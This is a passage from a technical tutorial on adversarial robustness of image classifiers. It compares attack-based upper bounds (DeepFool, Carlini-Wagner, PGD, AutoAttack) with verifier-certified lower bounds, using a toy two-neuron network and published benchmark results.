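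2. Divide each margin by the length of its gradient. This estimates the distance to a tie with that rival. Pick the rival with the smallest estimate.
3. Move by −g∇g/‖∇g‖², which would reach the tie exactly if the margin were linear.
4. Stop if the prediction has changed. Otherwise return to step 1.

For the ℓ∞ norm, the algorithm divides the margin by the gradient's ℓ1 norm, the same dual norm used in the verifiers, and moves each coordinate by that amount against the gradient's sign. The steps often end on the boundary, where two classes tie, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total perturbation by 1.02 to cross it.

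In the two-neuron network, DeepFool fails immediately. Both ReLUs have input zero at the centre, and common software sets the derivative of the ReLU at zero to 0. The gradient of the margin is then (0, 0), and step 2 divides by zero. If the derivative were set to 1, the gradient would be (−2, 0) and a single step would reach (0.5, 0), the exact answer. However, DeepFool can fail under any convention, because both neurons are off wherever x1 < −|x2|, which makes the margin constant and its gradient zero. This region covers a quarter of the square.

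Moving the starting point slightly to the right fixes this. At (0.1, 0) both neurons are on, the margin is 0.8 and the gradient is (−2, 0). The step is 0.8/4 · (2, 0) = (0.4, 0), which leads to (0.5, 0), at distance 1/2 from the centre. The linearisation is exact because the start and end lie in the same linear region. The factor of 1.02 then gives a true adversarial example at distance 0.51, and factors closer to 1 bring the distance arbitrarily close to 1/2.

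Displacing the starting point upwards works less well. At (0, 0.1) only the first neuron is active, the margin is 0.9 and the gradient is (−1, −1). The step leads to (0.45, 0.55), where the classes tie. This point is 0.55 from the centre in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.71 in the ℓ2 norm, although r* is 1/2 in both. DeepFool stops at the first crossing and does not look for a nearer one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the algorithm greedy and do not claim that it reaches the optimum. Abdollahpourrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *Revisiting DeepFool*, judged that existing methods for finding the minimal ℓ2 perturbation either require a lot of computation or are not very accurate.

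### Carlini and Wagner: a penalty with a search over its constant

Carlini and Wagner's attack keeps the size of the perturbation in view throughout. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives the objective of the ℓ2 version as

‖δ‖² + c · L(x0 + δ).

Here L is a loss that is zero or less exactly when the network misclassifies the input, as *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) explains. One such loss is the margin, cut off at zero. The constant c sets the penalty for a correct classification. If c is too small, a small perturbation that does not change the prediction minimizes the objective. If c is too large, the norm has little effect on the objective, and gradient descent may end up further from x0 than necessary.

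The attack therefore searches over c, raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success. This search would be fully justified if each minimisation were exact. Let δ1 and δ2 be the minimisers for constants c1 < c2, with losses L1 and L2. At its own constant, each minimiser has an objective value no larger than the other's, and adding these two inequalities gives (c2 − c1)(L2 − L1) ≤ 0. The same inequalities show that a larger c never gives a larger loss or a smaller norm, so the smallest c that produces an adversarial example gives the smallest adversarial norm in the search. But gradient descent on a network may stop at a local minimum, and then this ordering can fail.

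On the two-neuron network, an attack started at (0.1, 0) moves along the x1 axis. Up to the boundary, its objective is x1² + c(1 − 2x1), which is smallest at x1 = c. With c = 0.25, the attack stops at (0.25, 0), where the margin is still 0.5. With c at 1/2 or more, it reaches (0.5, 0). An attack started at the centre never moves, whatever the value of c, because both terms of the objective have zero gradient there.

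The search takes a lot of computation. Carlini's (2016) implementation of the ℓ2 attack, *l2_attack.py*, allowed nine values of c with up to 10,000 gradient steps for each, or up to 90,000 steps per input.

### FMN: changing the radius along the way

Later attacks avoid the outer search by adjusting the radius while they run. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) is one of these. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, build its radius rule into a new attack, APGD_min:

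- The attack takes gradient steps and projects each result back into a ball around x0.
- It remembers the smallest adversarial perturbation found so far.
- After a successful step, it shrinks the ball towards the size of that perturbation. After an unsuccessful one, it expands the ball.
- The changes get smaller over time, so the radius settles.

The first radius comes from the same estimate that DeepFool uses, the margin divided by the dual norm of the gradient. (At the centre of the two-neuron network, this again means dividing by zero.)

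Suppose a simplified version of the attack has reached (0.8, 0) in that network, and its later steps always go to the right-hand edge of the ball. It changes the radius by 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent in turn, shrinking the ball after a success and enlarging it after a failure. The radii are then 0.8, 0.6, 0.48, 0.552, 0.497 and 0.522. The attack fails at 0.48 and 0.497 and succeeds at the others, so it ends with r_up = 0.522 after six steps. The attack can return to smaller radii after a failure.

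*HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) improved FMN by trying different losses, optimisers and step-size schedules. Like FMN, DDN (Decoupled Direction and Norm), an ℓ2 attack in the benchmarks below, adjusts the norm separately from the direction.

### PGD and bisection on the budget

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard fixed-budget attack. For the ℓ∞ norm, Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, gives the update as

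x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇L(x))).

L is now a loss that grows as the network's confidence in the true class falls, usually the cross-entropy. Each step moves every coordinate by α in the direction that increases L. The projection Π then clips each coordinate to within ε of its value in x0. For images, the attack also clips to the valid pixel range. Durgule starts from a random point in the ball, takes 20 steps of size α = ε/4 and repeats the run three times. It counts an input as robust only if every run fails.

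With ε = 0.6, the step size is 0.15. Starting from (0.1, 0) in the two-neuron network, the attack visits x1 = 0.25, 0.4, 0.55 and 0.6, where the projection stops it. The third point is already adversarial at distance 0.55, but the last is at distance 0.6. Cinà and colleagues note that many implementations return only the last point, which may not be the best. Their benchmark therefore records every point an attack visits and keeps the closest adversarial one.

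To get a small r_up from PGD, one runs it at different budgets ε. Cinà and colleagues double ε after each failure and halve it after each success until they have both a failing and a successful budget, then bisect between them. For the ℓ∞ norm they start at 1/255, and they try at most ten budgets.

Bisection over the attack budget resembles the search that Fast-Lin and CROWN use. However, a successful attack proves that a ball is unsafe, while a failed attack doesn't prove that it is safe. After an attack fails at some budget, bisection still tries only larger ones, as if no adversarial example existed at that budget.

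In the two-neuron network, PGD with a random start succeeds with probability 3/4 at any ε above 1/2, given enough steps, and fails whenever it starts in the flat quarter. One unlucky start is enough to spoil the search:

| ε tried | Adversarial example exists? | PGD | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no | fails | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | yes | fails (flat start) | 0.75 to 1 |
| 0.875 | yes | succeeds | 0.75 to 0.875 |
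| 0.8125 | yes | succeeds | 0.75 to 0.8125 |

The upper end, 0.8125, is a valid upper bound on r*, but the lower end, 0.75, is not a lower bound, because r* is 0.5. Further bisection can only bring the budget down towards 0.75. It helps to report the smallest adversarial perturbation found in any run instead of the last successful ε, and to retry failed budgets from new starting points.

A larger ball contains every adversarial example of a smaller one, so an ideal attack would succeed at least as often in it, but real attacks sometimes succeed less often. In *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) ran APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, with a fixed ℓ1 budget on a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attack succeeded on 63.5 per cent of images. When they also capped the change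 to each coordinate at 4/255, success rose to 67.25 per cent, although the cap only removes possible perturbations. They varied this cap and not ε, but their explanation, that an optimiser with limited computation behaves differently in a different set, also applies to ε.

### Why an attack returns a loose bound

**Flat or uninformative gradients.** The flat quarter of the two-neuron network is the simplest case. The loss can also shrink a usable gradient to almost nothing. With two classes and margin m, the gradient of the cross-entropy is the gradient of the margin multiplied by −1/(1 + e^m), which is tiny when the network is confident. Multiplying both scores of the two-neuron network by 200 changes neither its predictions nor r*. But the margin at (0.1, 0) is now 160, and the size of the factor is about 10⁻⁷⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD with cross-entropy then doesn't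 move from this point, although it succeeded from there before the scaling. DeepFool isn't affected, because it divides the margin of 160 by a gradient of length 400 and gets the same step of 0.4 as before.

Something similar happened with defensive distillation, an early defence. It divides the scores by a constant during training and drops the division afterwards, which leaves the network with very large scores. Carlini and Wagner recount that the defence had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 to 0.5 per cent. Their own attacks succeeded on every image, so the earlier attacks had missed adversarial examples that existed.

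A loss based on the margin avoids this vanishing. Some attacks use the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so rescaling the scores does not change the loss. The choice of loss can matter a great deal. On ImageNet in the ℓ2 norm, Cinà and colleagues found that one library's version of APGD scored 95.9 per cent on their measure of attack quality, described below, while the original code scored 36.2 per cent. The library used DLR by default and the original used cross-entropy, but Cinà and colleagues did not test whether this accounts for the whole difference.

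Other networks have gradients that are large but misleading. One CIFAR-10 network in *AttackBench* keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so its scores jump as the input changes. Foolbox's version of DeepFool found an ℓ2 adversarial example for every input of this network, but scored only 0.9 per cent for quality because the examples were so far from the inputs. FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), another linearisation attack, fell from 96.9 per cent on an undefended network to 1.2 per cent on this one, while APGD in the same library fell only from 96.8 to 95.8. DeepFool and FAB probably did badly because they set their step length from the size of the gradient. Nearly all the top-ranked attacks normalise the gradient first. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* had already described gradient attacks in 2019 as fast but brittle, and attacks that use only the network's outputs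 as fairly reliable but slow.

**An attack can fail because it takes too few steps or steps of the wrong size.** PGD with 20 steps of ε/4 can move each coordinate by up to 5ε, enough to cross the ball from any start. With two steps of 0.15 from (0.1, 0), it would stop at 0.4 and report a failure. Steps that are too long jump past the nearest boundary, so good attacks shorten them as they go. None of the top-ranked attacks in *AttackBench* keeps its step size fixed. A loss that has stopped changing doesn't show that the attack has found the best point, since in the flat quarter the loss never changes. Durgule found that average loss curves looked much alike for adversarially trained networks whose measured robustness differed substantially.

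**An unlucky start.** Random restarts help an attack to succeed, and also to find a closer point. In the upper quarter of the two-neuron network, the gradient pushes both coordinates up equally. An attack that starts there keeps x2 above x1 and never enters the right-hand quarter, where the nearest ℓ2 adversarial examples lie. If the attack follows the gradient closely and keeps reducing the radius, the bound it approaches depends only on where it started:

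| Starting region | Gradient of the margin | ℓ∞ bound | ℓ2 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, x1 < −\|x2\| | (0, 0) | none | none |
| Right, x1 > \|x2\| | (−2, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Upper, x2 > \|x1\| | (−1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.707 |
| Lower, x2 < −\|x1\| | (−1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.707 |

After three random starts, the chance of having no upper bound is (1/4)³, or about 1.6 per cent. The chance of not having found the exact ℓ2 distance is (3/4)³, or about 42 per cent, and it takes 17 starts to reduce this below 1 per cent.

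Restarts use computation that the attack could use elsewhere. One library's version of APGD uses five random starts, while the original uses one. Under the same limit on computation, the library's version had an ℓ1 score of 26 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.9 per cent for the original. Cinà and colleagues explain that the restarts used up the permitted computation before the search reached small perturbation budgets.

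An untargeted attack may move toward the wrong class that looks closest at the start and miss another whose boundary is nearer. Carlini and Wagner regard an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for attacking every class separately and keeping the closest result. Attacking every class takes a lot of computation when there are 1,000, so Scionis and colleagues target only the nine most likely wrong classes. If a targeted attack ends in a wrong class other than its target, its perturbation still counts, because any change of prediction gives an upper bound on the untargeted distance.

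According to *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026), Croce and Hein attributed the limits of earlier evaluations mainly to fixed step sizes and a lack of diversity among attacks. They proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks: APGD with two different losses, FAB, and Square, which uses no gradients. To compute an upper bound, one can run several attacks on each input and keep the smallest adversarial perturbation that any of them finds. Adding a weak attack takes more computation but cannot loosen the bound.

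### How far attacks fall short of the best known result

Papers that introduce an attack usually report that it beats its predecessors, but each uses its own networks, settings and computing limits. Their rankings are now mainly of historical interest. *AttackBench* (May 2025 version) compares 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per input. For each input, it takes the smallest distance any implementation found as the best known result and measures how close each attack comes to it.

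The measure is called optimality. Cinà and colleagues define it by areas under curves, but it also has a simple form in terms of distances. Let ε0 be the largest of the best known distances for a given network, and count any larger distance, or a failure, as ε0. If an attack's average distance over the correctly classified inputs is d and the average best known distance is d*, then

optimality = (ε0 − d)/(ε0 − d*).

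The table gives averages over five CIFAR-10 networks, using the best implementation of the winning attack and the weakest implementations of the older methods.

| Norm | Best single attack | Optimality | DeepFool | One gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | – | 28.0% |
| ℓ2 | DDN | 92.9% | 32.3% | 37.9% |
| ℓ∞ | APGD, targeted | 97.6% | 46.8% | 62.9% |

PDPGD, a primal-dual method, is another minimum-norm attack. On four ImageNet networks, the best attack reached about 98 per cent or more in each of these norms. No attack reached 100 per cent anywhere, so even the best attacks missed some closer adversarial examples that others found.

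By the formula, the average excess of r_up over the best known distance is (1 − optimality) · (ε0 − d*), so an attack with an optimality of 99 per cent can still be off by more than 1 per cent. At that optimality, the average r_up is 9 per cent too large if the most robust input has ten times the average distance, and 1 per cent too large if it has twice the average. These scores therefore cannot be converted into interval ratios without the underlying distances.

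In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues extended the comparison to 30 defended networks and to combinations of attacks. Their pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, with random restarts and targeted runs where these apply. They chose sets of runs from this pool that use at most 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per input in total, and tested them on 13 networks they had not used to choose the sets. The table compares AutoAttack with the largest set.

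| Norm | AutoAttack, mean | AutoAttack, lowest | 12,000-pass set, mean | 12,000-pass set, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 96.3% | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 93.7% | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.6% | 99.1% |

The comparison is a little unfair to AutoAttack. It works at one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at about ten budgets and interpolated between them. The best known distances also come from the same pool of attacks as the competing sets. A direct count at a single budget avoids the interpolation. On one ImageNet network at an ℓ2 budget of 3, AutoAttack left 20.3 per cent of the inputs correctly classified. The chosen attacks left 16.8 per cent with 4,000 passes and 15.5 per cent with 12,000, so AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at least 4.8 per cent of the inputs. In the ℓ∞ norm, AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 percentage points on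 average at the standard budgets, so running both is worthwhile.

How the selection algorithm divided its 12,000 passes also suggests which repairs help. In the ℓ∞ norm, it gave 8,700 passes to random restarts and only 100 to targeted runs. In the ℓ2 norm, it gave 4,000 to restarts and 4,700 to targeted runs. Raising the allowance from 4,000 to 12,000 passes increased the mean optimality by 1.1 percentage points in the ℓ1 norm, 0.7 in the ℓ2 norm and 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm.

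All these figures are relative to the best known result, which is itself only an upper bound. Exact distances are needed to determine how far it lies above r*. The pool of Scionis and colleagues contains only gradient-based attacks, and they warn that it does not faithfully evaluate defences that hide or distort gradients. Such attacks can all fail together. At the centre of the two-neuron network, every method in this section that starts from x0 itself and follows the gradient finds no adversarial example, although one lies just beyond distance 1/2.

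## Matching the two bounds and measuring the width

A certified lower bound and an attack upper bound form an interval only if they bound the same distance. They usually come from separate programs, and a difference in settings can make the interval too wide, too narrow or meaningless.

### What has to match

The verifier and the attack should use the same network, preprocessing, norm, permitted pixel values, target class and set of inputs. Some mismatches only widen the interval. A lower bound stays valid if the verifier covers more perturbations than the distance allows, because its proof still includes all the permitted ones. An upper bound stays valid if the attack searches only some of the permitted perturbations, because any adversarial example it finds is still permitted. But if the verifier covers too few perturbations or the attack searches beyond the permitted ones, the interval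 can look too narrow, and the lower bound can even exceed the upper one.

The verifier and the attack must run on the same weights, because a retrained or compressed copy of a network has its own r*, and a bound for one copy may not hold for the other. The verification competition VNN-COMP avoids this problem by giving every tool the same network file in a standard format (Kaulen et al.).

Preprocessing can change the unit of measurement. Many image classifiers subtract a mean from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation before the first layer. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 0.1 to a pixel becomes a change of 0.4 at the first layer. Suppose the lower and upper bounds in pixel units are 0.02 and 0.1, a ratio of 5. A verifier that receives the network without the preprocessing step reports the lower bound as 0.08, and the ratio appears to be 1.25 if the upper bound is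 still in pixel units. If the colour channels have different standard deviations, no single factor converts the radius exactly, but multiplying an ℓ∞ radius by the smallest standard deviation still gives a valid lower bound.

An adversarial perturbation can be measured in any norm, so an ℓ2 attack also provides an ℓ∞ upper bound, though often a loose one. Certificates are harder to convert. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is never larger than its ℓ2 norm, so an ℓ∞ certificate of radius r also covers the ℓ2 ball of radius r. But an ℓ2 certificate of radius r covers only the ℓ∞ ball of radius r/√d, where d is the input dimension. For MNIST, that radius is r/28.

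Papers also define the ball differently. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) includes only images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, while *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) sets no such limit. In the two-neuron network, requiring x1 ≤ 0.4 excludes the point (0.5, 0). The nearest boundary points are then (0.4, 0.6) and (0.4, −0.6), and r* rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Fast-Lin, applied to the unrestricted ball, still certifies 1/3, while an attack that respects the limit can at best approach 0.6. The interval is valid, but its ratio is 1.8 instead of 1.5.

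If the settings are reversed, a verifier that uses the limit might certify 0.55 while an attack that ignores it finds (0.51, 0). The lower bound would then exceed the upper bound, even though neither program made a mistake.

The target class matters in a similar way. Suppose an input has three rival classes at distances 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The untargeted distance r* is 0.2, but the average distance to a random target is 0.3. A verifier that draws the furthest class might certify 0.35, which is larger than r* and therefore not a lower bound on it. Combining such bounds with an untargeted attack makes the interval look too narrow. A random-target attack causes a smaller problem, because its result is still an upper bound on r*, though a looser one. If the verifier and the attack use the same random target for each input, they bracket the distance to that class, but not r*.

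Finally, both averages must cover the same inputs. If the verifier runs on 100 images and the attack, which needs less compute, runs on 10,000, part of the difference between the averages comes from using different sets of images.

### Four measures of width

The simplest measure of the width is the difference, r_up − r_low. It is in the same units as the input, so it depends on the norm and on how the pixels are scaled. The interval ratio, r_up / r_low, does not change if we multiply all distances by a constant, but it is undefined when the verifier certifies nothing and r_low is 0.

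In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues use a percentage gap:

percentage gap = 100 · (r_up − r_low) / r_up = 100 · (1 − 1/ratio).

A ratio of 1.5 corresponds to a gap of 33 per cent, a ratio of 2 to 50 per cent and a ratio of 10 to 90 per cent. The gap remains usable when r_low is 0, where it equals 100 per cent, but it compresses large ratios into a small range. Increasing the ratio from 10 to 20 widens the gap by only 5 percentage points.

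The fourth measure is the share of inputs undecided at a fixed budget ε, meaning those with r_low < ε < r_up. It requires only one verifier query and one attack per input but depends heavily on the choice of ε.

The following numbers are invented to show how these measures can disagree.

| Input (invented) | r_low | r_up | Difference | Ratio | Percentage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 5 | 80% |
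| 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 17% |
| Average | 0.043 | 0.070 | 0.027 | 2.73 | 49% |

The average of the ratios is 2.73, but the ratio of the average bounds is 0.070/0.043, or about 1.62. The second figure is also an average of the ratios, weighted by each input's r_low. Input 3 has ten times the weight of input 1, so its narrow interval dominates the average. Geometric means avoid this disagreement because the geometric mean of the ratios, 2.29 here, always equals the ratio of the geometric means.

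At ε = 0.03, two of the three inputs are undecided. At 0.07 none is, because the attack has succeeded on inputs 1 and 2 and the verifier has certified input 3, even though no interval has become narrower. At 0.11, input 3 is undecided. The area under the curve of the undecided share against ε equals the average difference between the upper and lower bounds, because each input is undecided only when ε lies within its interval. Testing at a single budget gives one point on this curve.

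The ratio of two average bounds can differ from the ratio for a typical input. For one ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, Salman and colleagues report a mean lower bound of 0.00414 and a mean upper bound of 0.01097 over ten images. These imply a gap of 62 per cent, or a ratio of 2.6. The median gap over the same images is 40 per cent, or a ratio of about 1.7, so some of the images must have had gaps above 62 per cent. It is best to compute the ratio for each input and report the median and the spread. If a paper gives only average bounds, their ratio should be labelled as a ratio of averages.

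### Inputs without two usable bounds

Some inputs are misclassified before any perturbation. They need no special treatment if r* is the distance to a change of prediction, but if r* is the distance to a wrong label, both bounds are 0 and their ratio is undefined. Researchers usually exclude these inputs and report how many there were. A comparison of two networks should use only the inputs that both classify correctly, since otherwise the networks are evaluated on different inputs.

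When an attack fails, r_up has no finite value. Dropping the input would bias the average towards inputs that are easy to attack, and substituting the largest ε tried would be wrong because the attack found no adversarial example within that distance. One can instead set r_up to infinity and report medians, which stay finite as long as fewer than half the attacks fail. Often one can also get a crude finite bound from a test image that the network assigns to a different class, since any such image formally counts as an adversarial example. Its ℓ∞ distance from the input is at most 1 when pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and bisecting the line between the two images lowers the bound further.

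When a verifier times out at some ε, that run doesn't establish whether the input is robust at ε. The lower bound remains the largest radius the verifier certified, or 0 if there is none, and the upper bound remains the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation found. Leaving out inputs with timeouts would make the intervals look narrower than they are, because those inputs often have the widest intervals.

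### When the bounds contradict each other

If r_low is larger than r_up, there is an error in the verifier, the attack or the matching of their settings. The upper bound is easier to check, by rerunning the network on the stored adversarial example and measuring the perturbation again. The organisers of VNN-COMP 2025 similarly recomputed network outputs from the counterexample inputs and ignored the outputs that tools had listed. If the adversarial example passes the check and the settings match, the certificate is wrong.

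This check misses many errors when the interval is wide. In the two-neuron network, a faulty verifier might report a lower bound of 0.53, which is above the true distance of 0.5. If the attack's upper bound were 0.55, the check would not expose the fault. Testing a verifier on small networks whose exact distances are known is therefore useful.

Another check is whether a tighter method certifies a radius at least as large as a looser one. Salman and colleagues compared Wong and Kolter's bound with a version that solves the last linear program exactly and so can never be looser at a given radius. On one untrained CIFAR-10 network, the exact version gave a smaller average radius, 0.00852 against 0.00893. This need not be a bug. To save time, they stopped the slower search once ε was changing by less than 5 per cent of the faster method's radius, which could explain the 4.6 per cent difference.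 Any comparison should therefore take search tolerances into account.

Verifiers do have bugs. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points near the edge of certain balls while resisting attacks elsewhere. They kept 206 of these planted adversarial examples, all of which had escaped both AutoAttack and a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. Any verifier that certifies one of these balls is wrong. (The planted examples are also a warning about upper bounds, since strong attacks missed every one of them.)

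Two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, failed on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its mean. α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with a search over cases, won VNN-COMP in 2025, and NeuralSAT came second. On a network with nine planted examples, each tool certified all nine unsafe balls in one of its modes. Zhou and colleagues traced the fault to a software library that both tools used. It computed bounds as if each pooling window started where the previous one ended, and gave no warning when this made the bounds wrong. The library's developers have since fixed the fault. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code.

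A 2023 version of a third tool, Marabou, certified 29 of 30 unsafe balls across three networks with other kinds of layers, and the cause remains unknown. In VNN-COMP 2023, Marabou had reported every instance of one benchmark as verified. No participant could produce a counterexample, and the result only later turned out to be unsound. None of the tools certified an unsafe ball on the plain ReLU networks in *SoundnessBench*, which have fully connected or convolutional layers and no pooling.

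### Certificates and rounding errors

The proofs behind certified bounds assume exact arithmetic on real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so they round after almost every operation. This rounding can affect both the verifier's calculation and the network's output.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), by Tobler and colleagues, gives an example of a rounding error in an earlier certifier. They tested it on a network with one input x and two scores, t·x and −t·x, where t is a tiny constant. The prediction changes at x = 0, so inputs near 0 have a very small r*. The certifier rounded the Lipschitz constant of the margin down to 0. Since the certified radius is the margin divided by this constant, the certifier would have certified any radius. Tobler and colleagues avoid this by calculating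 with exact fractions.

Even if the verifier calculates exactly, the deployed network still rounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a bound that is correct for the network in real arithmetic need not hold for the deployed network, whose output can depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

Jia and Rinard demonstrated the problem on trained networks. They took images that MIPVerify, a complete verifier, had certified only narrowly, and ran each network with five implementations of convolution that are mathematically equivalent but round differently. In 82 of 320 cases, they found an adversarial example inside the certified ball. With the same weights, the count ranged from 8 of 64 cases to 32 of 64, depending on the implementation. CROWN's bounds were too loose to certify any of the narrowly certified MNIST images, so it gave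 no false certificates for them. It did falsely certify a network that Jia and Rinard had built to exploit rounding.

How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the rounding errors. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested Tobler and colleagues' certifier on three networks running in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Murray found false ℓ2 certificates, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii normally used for these networks (0.141 to 0.3), a search among ordinary 8-bit images found none. Murray then altered the networks by adding large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors behind. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and the search refuted 24 of 9,549 MNIST certificates and 7.9 per cent of those for CIFAR-10.

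For an ordinarily trained network and a wide interval, rounding is therefore unlikely to change r_low noticeably. It matters when the bounds almost meet, when the network runs at low precision, or when the weights come from an untrusted source. Reporting a slightly smaller radius is a sensible precaution, but Jia and Rinard stress that it gives no guarantee. A strict proof has to bound the rounding errors themselves. Murray does this by adding a separate limit on how much they can change the scores.

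### Bracketing every input with parallel queries

Bosman and colleagues obtain both bounds from the same complete verifier, so most of the matching conditions hold automatically. For each input, they search a fixed grid of budgets. The largest certified budget, which they call the empirical critical ε, is r_low, and the smallest budget at which the verifier finds an adversarial example is r_up. Measuring that example's actual norm might lower r_up a little. They call the difference r_up − r_low the verification gap, and it cannot be smaller than the grid spacing.

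An ordinary binary search runs one query at a time, and the queries close to r* tend to be the slowest. Bosman and colleagues therefore use k-binary search, which runs k queries at once and divides the remaining range into k + 1 equal parts. In the two-neuron network, with k = 2 and a range from 0 to 1.2, the search starts with budgets of 0.4 and 0.8. The verifier certifies 0.4 and finds an adversarial example at 0.8, so the next budgets are about 0.53 and 0.67. If the query at 0.53 produces an adversarial example first, the search cancels the one at 0.67, because the larger ball contains the same example. Likewise, a certificate at 0.67 would make the query at 0.53 unnecessary.

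Bosman and colleagues tested the method on 12 fully connected MNIST networks with up to 100 training and 100 test images each, leaving out misclassified images. The grid had 200 budgets from 0.001 to 0.399, and each query could take up to an hour. On the training images, running two queries at once cut the average wait per image by 31 per cent, from 9,781 to 6,717 seconds, but used 25 per cent more processor time. Running eight cut the wait to 4,433 seconds but used more than twice the original processor time. With 16, the wait grew again, which they attribute to each query having less memory. With k = 2, timeouts and other failures left unresolved budgets between the bounds for only 61 of 2,301 combinations of network and image.

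The resulting distributions contain more information than a count at one budget. At ε = 0.012, the verifier certified 100 per cent of the training images for one network and 93 per cent for another. At ε = 0.04, the order reversed, with 49 per cent certified for the first network and 66 per cent for the second.

For 11 of the 12 networks, the lower bounds were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the distances follow a bell curve. If this holds, distances vary between inputs by factors more than by fixed amounts, which is another reason to prefer ratios and geometric means. But the evidence is modest. With about 100 images per network, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the observed and proposed distributions, failed to reject the log-normal curve. When Bosman and colleagues used 400 images for five of the networks, the test no longer supported the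 fit. They consider the test too strict for large samples from a grid. But a larger sample also makes real departures easier to detect, so the curve may be only an approximation. Most of the adversarially trained networks did not follow it.

On harder datasets, timeouts and memory limits made the distributions less clear. For CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (photographs of German traffic signs), Bosman and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on graphics processors. They could not reliably cancel running queries on this hardware, so they returned to ordinary binary search with steps of 1/255 (about 0.004). The table gives results on test images for three fully connected networks, each with ordinary training and with PGD-based adversarial training.

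| Network | Training | Images with unresolved budgets between the bounds | Images with no resolved query | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, relu_4_1024 | ordinary | 19% | 0% | 0.003 |
| | adversarial | 31% | 0% | 0.003 |
| CIFAR-10, 7_1024 | ordinary | 44% | 30% | 0.008 |
| | adversarial | 30% | 62% | 0.023 |
| GTSRB, 7_1024 | ordinary | 63% | 0% | 0.010 |
| | adversarial | 85% | 0% | 0.029 |

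On the adversarially trained GTSRB network, the average difference is about seven grid steps, so the failed queries limit the precision far more than the grid does. For CIFAR-10, the average difference of 0.023 after adversarial training leaves out the 62 per cent of images for which no query finished, twice the share before adversarial training. The fall from 44 to 30 per cent in the share of images with unresolved budgets between the bounds is therefore not enough to show an improvement.

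## How wide the interval is in published measurements

In 2018, Weng and colleagues published certified radii and attack distances for the same networks, images and target classes. Dividing the attack distances by the certified radii gives interval ratios for networks with thousands of neurons, which were far too large for the exact solvers of the time. Verifiers have improved a great deal since, so these ratios are out of date, but they are still informative because depth, norm and verifier varied while many other settings stayed fixed.

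### Fully connected networks in 2018

For each network, Weng and colleagues used 100 test images and drew a random target class for each. The lower bounds in the table come from Fast-Lin. The upper bounds for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 come from Carlini and Wagner's attack, and those for ℓ1 come from EAD, a related attack with an added ℓ1 penalty.

| Network | Average r_low, ℓ∞ | Average r_up, ℓ∞ | Ratio, ℓ∞ | Ratio, ℓ2 | Ratio, ℓ1 |
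|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0308 | 0.129 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.0222 | 0.148 | 6.7 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.130 | 15.8 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0017 | 0.0235 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 18.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 | 0.0009 | 0.0187 | 20.7 | 18.5 | 23.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0013 | 0.0218 | 16.3 | 16.4 | 25.7 |

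Weng and colleagues published the averages but not the ratios, so each ratio is a ratio of averages. The ratios are for the distance to a random class, not r*.

On MNIST, the ratio rises with depth in every norm, almost entirely because the lower bound falls. From two layers to four, Fast-Lin's average ℓ∞ radius falls by a factor of 3.7, while the attack distance is almost the same at both depths. This doesn't prove that the lower bound is the loose one, because the deeper network might be less robust and the attack might miss the closer adversarial examples. The comparison also uses only one trained network per depth.

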